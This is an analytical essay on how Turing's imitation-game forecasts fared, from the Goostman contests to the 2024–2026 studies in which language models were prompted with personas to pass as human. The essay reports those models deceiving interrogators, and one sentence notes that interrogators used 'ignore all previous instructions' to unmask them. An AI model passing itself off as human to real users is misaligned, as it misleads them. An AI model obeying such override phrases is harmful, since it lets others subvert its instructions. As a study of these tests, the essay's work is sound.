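Turing gave a later date on the radio in 1952. IEEE Spectrum reports that he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as Newman put it. That means 2052 at the earliest. The range of questions does not explain the later date, since the interrogator in 1950 could already ask about almost anything. Turing may have become more pessimistic, or he may have thought that winning over a jury required more than the 30 per cent in his forecast.

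Proudfoot uses the later date to argue that Turing's supposed prediction of a pass around 2000 is a myth. This is fair only if 30 per cent was never the pass mark, because Turing certainly predicted in 1950 that a machine would reach that figure by about 2000. On either explanation, he still called the game his test after giving a date for success half a century later than 2000, so the test did not depend on the forecast.

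## How the forecast turned out

### Storage

The storage figure, 10^9 bits or 125 megabytes, is the easiest part of Turing's forecast to check. A home computer bought in 2000 typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory and a hard disk of several gigabytes, so by then many households owned a machine with the storage Turing had in mind. Bishop (2010) calls this part of the forecast "relatively accurate", which if anything slightly understates its accuracy.

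But Turing also expected a program that fitted into such a machine to play the game well, and the programs that have since done so are much larger. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 6,500 times Turing's figure. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, as is common, would still leave the model about 1,600 times too big. A smaller program might manage, since Meta was not trying to win the imitation game in as little space as possible, but the best evidence for the rest of the forecast comes from machines far bigger than Turing thought necessary.

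Turing was less accurate about speed. He thought the machines of 1950 were already fast enough, but Llama performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, roughly 8 × 10^11 in all, for every word or piece of a word it writes. At about a thousand operations a second, the Manchester computer would have needed about 25 years to do the arithmetic for each word or piece of a word.

### Contests from 1990 to 2014

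In 2000 the nearest thing to the experiment Turing wanted was the Loebner Prize, in which chatbots tried to fool a panel of expert judges. Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* that the prize ran from 1990 to 2020 and no program was declared to have passed. The forecast could still have been right, because Turing had asked for average interrogators, and a program could reach his 30 per cent with them without satisfying the prize's judges. But the best chatbots were still struggling to reach that figure in other contests years later, so probably no one had a good enough program in 2000.

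Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised several of those later contests. In five-minute three-party games at the University of Reading in 2008, a chatbot called Elbot convinced 3 of 12 judges, or 25 per cent, that it was human. The organisers' web page, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, instead attributes the 25 per cent to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. With only 12 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval, meaning the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 9 to 53 per cent. In the long run, Elbot could have convinced few judges or been as convincing as a person.

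Judges could also be wrong about how well they had done. An Oxford philosophy professor and his students took part in nine of the 2008 games and wrote in a journal that the machines were easy to spot. Warwick and Shah (2015) report in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that the group identified the players correctly in only five of those games.

Goostman scored 29.17 per cent at Bletchley Park in 2012. The organisers used both two-party and three-party games there to find out which was harder for the machines, and the three-party game was. They announced a single figure for Goostman, so that score is hard to compare with results from three-party games alone.

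The contest that made Goostman famous took place at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Every game had three parties: a judge, a machine and a hidden human. Each of the 30 judges played five games, with a different machine and a different human each time, which made 150 games. In each game, the judge had five minutes to type to both players on a split screen. The judges and hidden humans included teenagers, journalists, a vet, a member of the House of Lords and some computer scientists. Sloman judged on the second day. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test with 33 per cent. Elbot scored 27 per cent and the other three machines between 7 and 20.

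The interval for 10 out of 30 runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the result is compatible with a long-run rate well below 30 per cent. Goostman was also the best of five entrants, so its score probably owed something to luck. Together the machines escaped detection in 20 per cent of their games. If each machine's true rate had been 20 per cent, at least one would still have fooled ten or more judges about a quarter of the time.

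The scoring is a more serious problem. Turing's interrogator has to say which player is which, but these judges marked each player separately as human, machine or "unsure". Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, counted "unsure" as a failure to identify the machine, and at least four of Goostman's ten successes were "unsure" verdicts. Two of those four judges had correctly marked the other player as human. They knew that one player was a machine, so they would presumably have identified Goostman if they had had to choose. At least four more judges called both players human, although the organisers had told them this was impossible.

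If the judges had been forced to choose between the two players, Goostman would have won about 6 games out of 30, or 20 per cent, by a rough estimate from the verdicts. This assumes that judges who gave both players the same mark, including the two who called both machines, would have tossed a coin. The organisers had considered a different count, in which a wrong verdict on the human also counts as a wrong identification. That would have given Goostman 13 out of 30, or 43 per cent, and they regarded their own 33 per cent as the strict figure.

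The organisers argue that they followed Turing's wording closely. They left conversation unrestricted, used his time limit, compared each machine directly with a human, and had independent adjudicators check the scores. One of the judges Goostman fooled was a robotics expert. When he asked Goostman how much it weighed, it replied that its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself.

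Critics objected that Goostman's persona, a child writing in a foreign language, gave it an excuse for bad grammar, ignorance and odd replies. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) points out that Loebner Prize entrants had long built excuses into their programs. It adds that Goostman relied on techniques from ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program, such as repeating the judge's words with small substitutions. Warwick and Shah reply that a machine needs some character to pass for a person, and that Goostman did not reveal the basis of its character in most of the ten games.

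Turing's forecast did not specify the age or fluency of the person a machine might pretend to be, so Goostman's persona does not disqualify it, though it does make the result less interesting. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson compares Goostman with Turing's imagined exchange about the sonnet, which he finds vastly better than anything a chatbot had managed. Turing evidently expected that a machine would have to talk well to reach his figure, but Goostman got near it mostly by changing the subject.

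The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also objected, saying that of course nobody had passed the test, because human-level AI was still a very long way off. He was assuming that the game is a test of human-level intelligence, so his objection doesn't apply to a forecast about how often people will guess wrong. Warwick and Shah, who had announced the pass, answered that passing has no relationship with human-like intelligence, which is closer to Sloman's view than Shanahan's was.

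They also disagreed with what they call "the Sloman view" of the time limit, that Turing may have meant five minutes with each player, or ten in all. They kept to five minutes in total, partly because the chatbots of the day could not imitate a human for longer. If Turing meant ten minutes, these contests were too short to test the forecast.

### Controlled experiments

Language models changed the results. In their 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had them play two-party games of up to five minutes. Each interrogator played one game, against a human, ELIZA, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. There were about a hundred games for each kind of opponent.

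The researchers prompted both OpenAI models to behave like a young person who typed in lower case, made spelling mistakes and was bad at maths. They also delayed the replies to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent and ELIZA in 22 per cent. They correctly identified the real humans only 67 per cent of the time.

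That last figure matters because, in a two-party game, the rate at which interrogators misidentify machines depends partly on how readily they call any player human. An interrogator who calls every player human will misidentify every machine. Comparing a 30 per cent misidentification rate with Turing's 70 per cent limit therefore requires the verdicts on humans as well. Suppose half the hidden players are human. Interrogators who recognise every human and take the machine for one in 30 per cent of its games are right 85 per cent of the time overall. If they recognise only 67 per cent of the humans, they are right 68.5 per cent of the time, which is within Turing's limit.

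By this calculation, interrogators would be right about 56 per cent of the time with GPT-4 and 72 per cent with ELIZA. ELIZA comes within three points of Turing's limit largely because the interrogators had grown suspicious of everyone. General suspicion cannot help the machine in this way in a three-party game with a forced choice, because calling one player human means calling the other a machine. In that format, a misidentification rate of 30 per cent always corresponds to Turing's limit.

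The three-party game is also harder for the machine, since the interrogator can compare it with a real person. In earlier three-party trials with older language models, interrogators caught the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator wrote to both players on a split screen for up to five minutes and then judged which was the human. This produced 1,023 games, but they were short, with a median of eight messages.

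The models played with one of two prompts. The shorter one contained the rules, some recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. The longer persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They later ran a version with 15-minute games, in which 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead.

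| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

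The percentages are misidentification rates, so Turing's forecast requires at least 30 per cent. Every model with the persona prompt was well above that. The lowest result, Llama's 45 per cent among undergraduates, has a 95 per cent interval of about 36 to 55. The 15-minute games also remove the worry about the time limit, because they allow more than seven minutes for each player. The forecast about the game therefore came true, but about 25 years late, since OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until 2025.

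The persona may explain GPT-4.5's success, as it did Goostman's. Without it, undergraduates correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine about 72 per cent of the time, just over Turing's limit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Their reply is fair when applied to the forecast, because Turing predicted that people would be able to program a computer to play well, and writing a prompt is a way of programming it. The persona also gave less excuse for poor answers than Goostman's did, at least with the undergraduates, who were comparing the machine with a fellow student and could ask about the campus.

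GPT-4.5 did better than Turing had forecast. Over both groups, interrogators judged it to be the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could reliably tell GPT-4.5 from a human, but they gave the two the wrong labels. Jones and Bergen explain that people compare each player with their own idea of how humans and AI systems behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real human does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

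The 2025 scores of ELIZA and the other machines are therefore a poor guide to how they would have done in 2000. Turing's forecast was about average interrogators at that time, who would have had much less practice because few people had talked to a capable chatbot.

The interrogators seldom asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the player to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. People who said they knew a lot about language models were no better at spotting them, so the choice of "average" interrogators may matter less than Turing expected. But Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts, and they suggest that specialists, practice or a cash reward might still make a difference.

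In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, but conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included captioning pictures and estimating colours. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time overall. Machines may therefore still be easier to detect in speech, but this does not count against the forecast, because Turing had the players type so that their voices would not matter.

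### Whether people speak of machines thinking

Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is harder to judge. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* takes it to mean that the general public would have no qualms about saying that machines think. On that reading, it arguably came true on time. By 2000 people said that a chess program was thinking about its move, and hardly anyone objected. Some chatbots now display "thinking" while they prepare an answer.

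But people also say that a car refuses to start. Listeners let such remarks pass as figures of speech and may not believe that the car has a will. Turing wrote of "general educated opinion" as well as the use of words, so he probably expected people to be speaking literally.

If so, educated people were still contradicting one another long after 2000. Warwick and Shah left readers to decide whether Goostman's answers were those of a thinking machine. They allowed that its score could be used to argue that it thinks, but also that this might be no more than calling something a duck because it looks and quacks like one. In 2026 Jones and Bergen, with much better machines, still called the game's link to intelligence the most controversial question about it. They suggest that the game measures how humanlike a player seems, which is no longer the same as intelligence now that computers excel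 at logic and arithmetic.

The Royal Society held a meeting in 2025 for the paper's 75th anniversary. Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* reports that the expert speakers reached a "fairly unanimous judgment", and the headline suggests that it was not favourable. But they were judging the test, and someone can think the test worthless and still believe that machines think, so the meeting is only indirect evidence about the second forecast.

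A survey that simply asked whether AI systems think would not settle the matter either, because some people would say yes but mean it only as a figure of speech. Turing's condition is also stricter than majority agreement, since one person is enough to contradict a speaker. If 80 per cent of educated people sincerely agreed that machines think, someone who said so to five educated people picked at random would still have about a two in three chance of facing at least one who disagreed. The second forecast remains in dispute, and on this stricter reading it would need near-consensus to come true.
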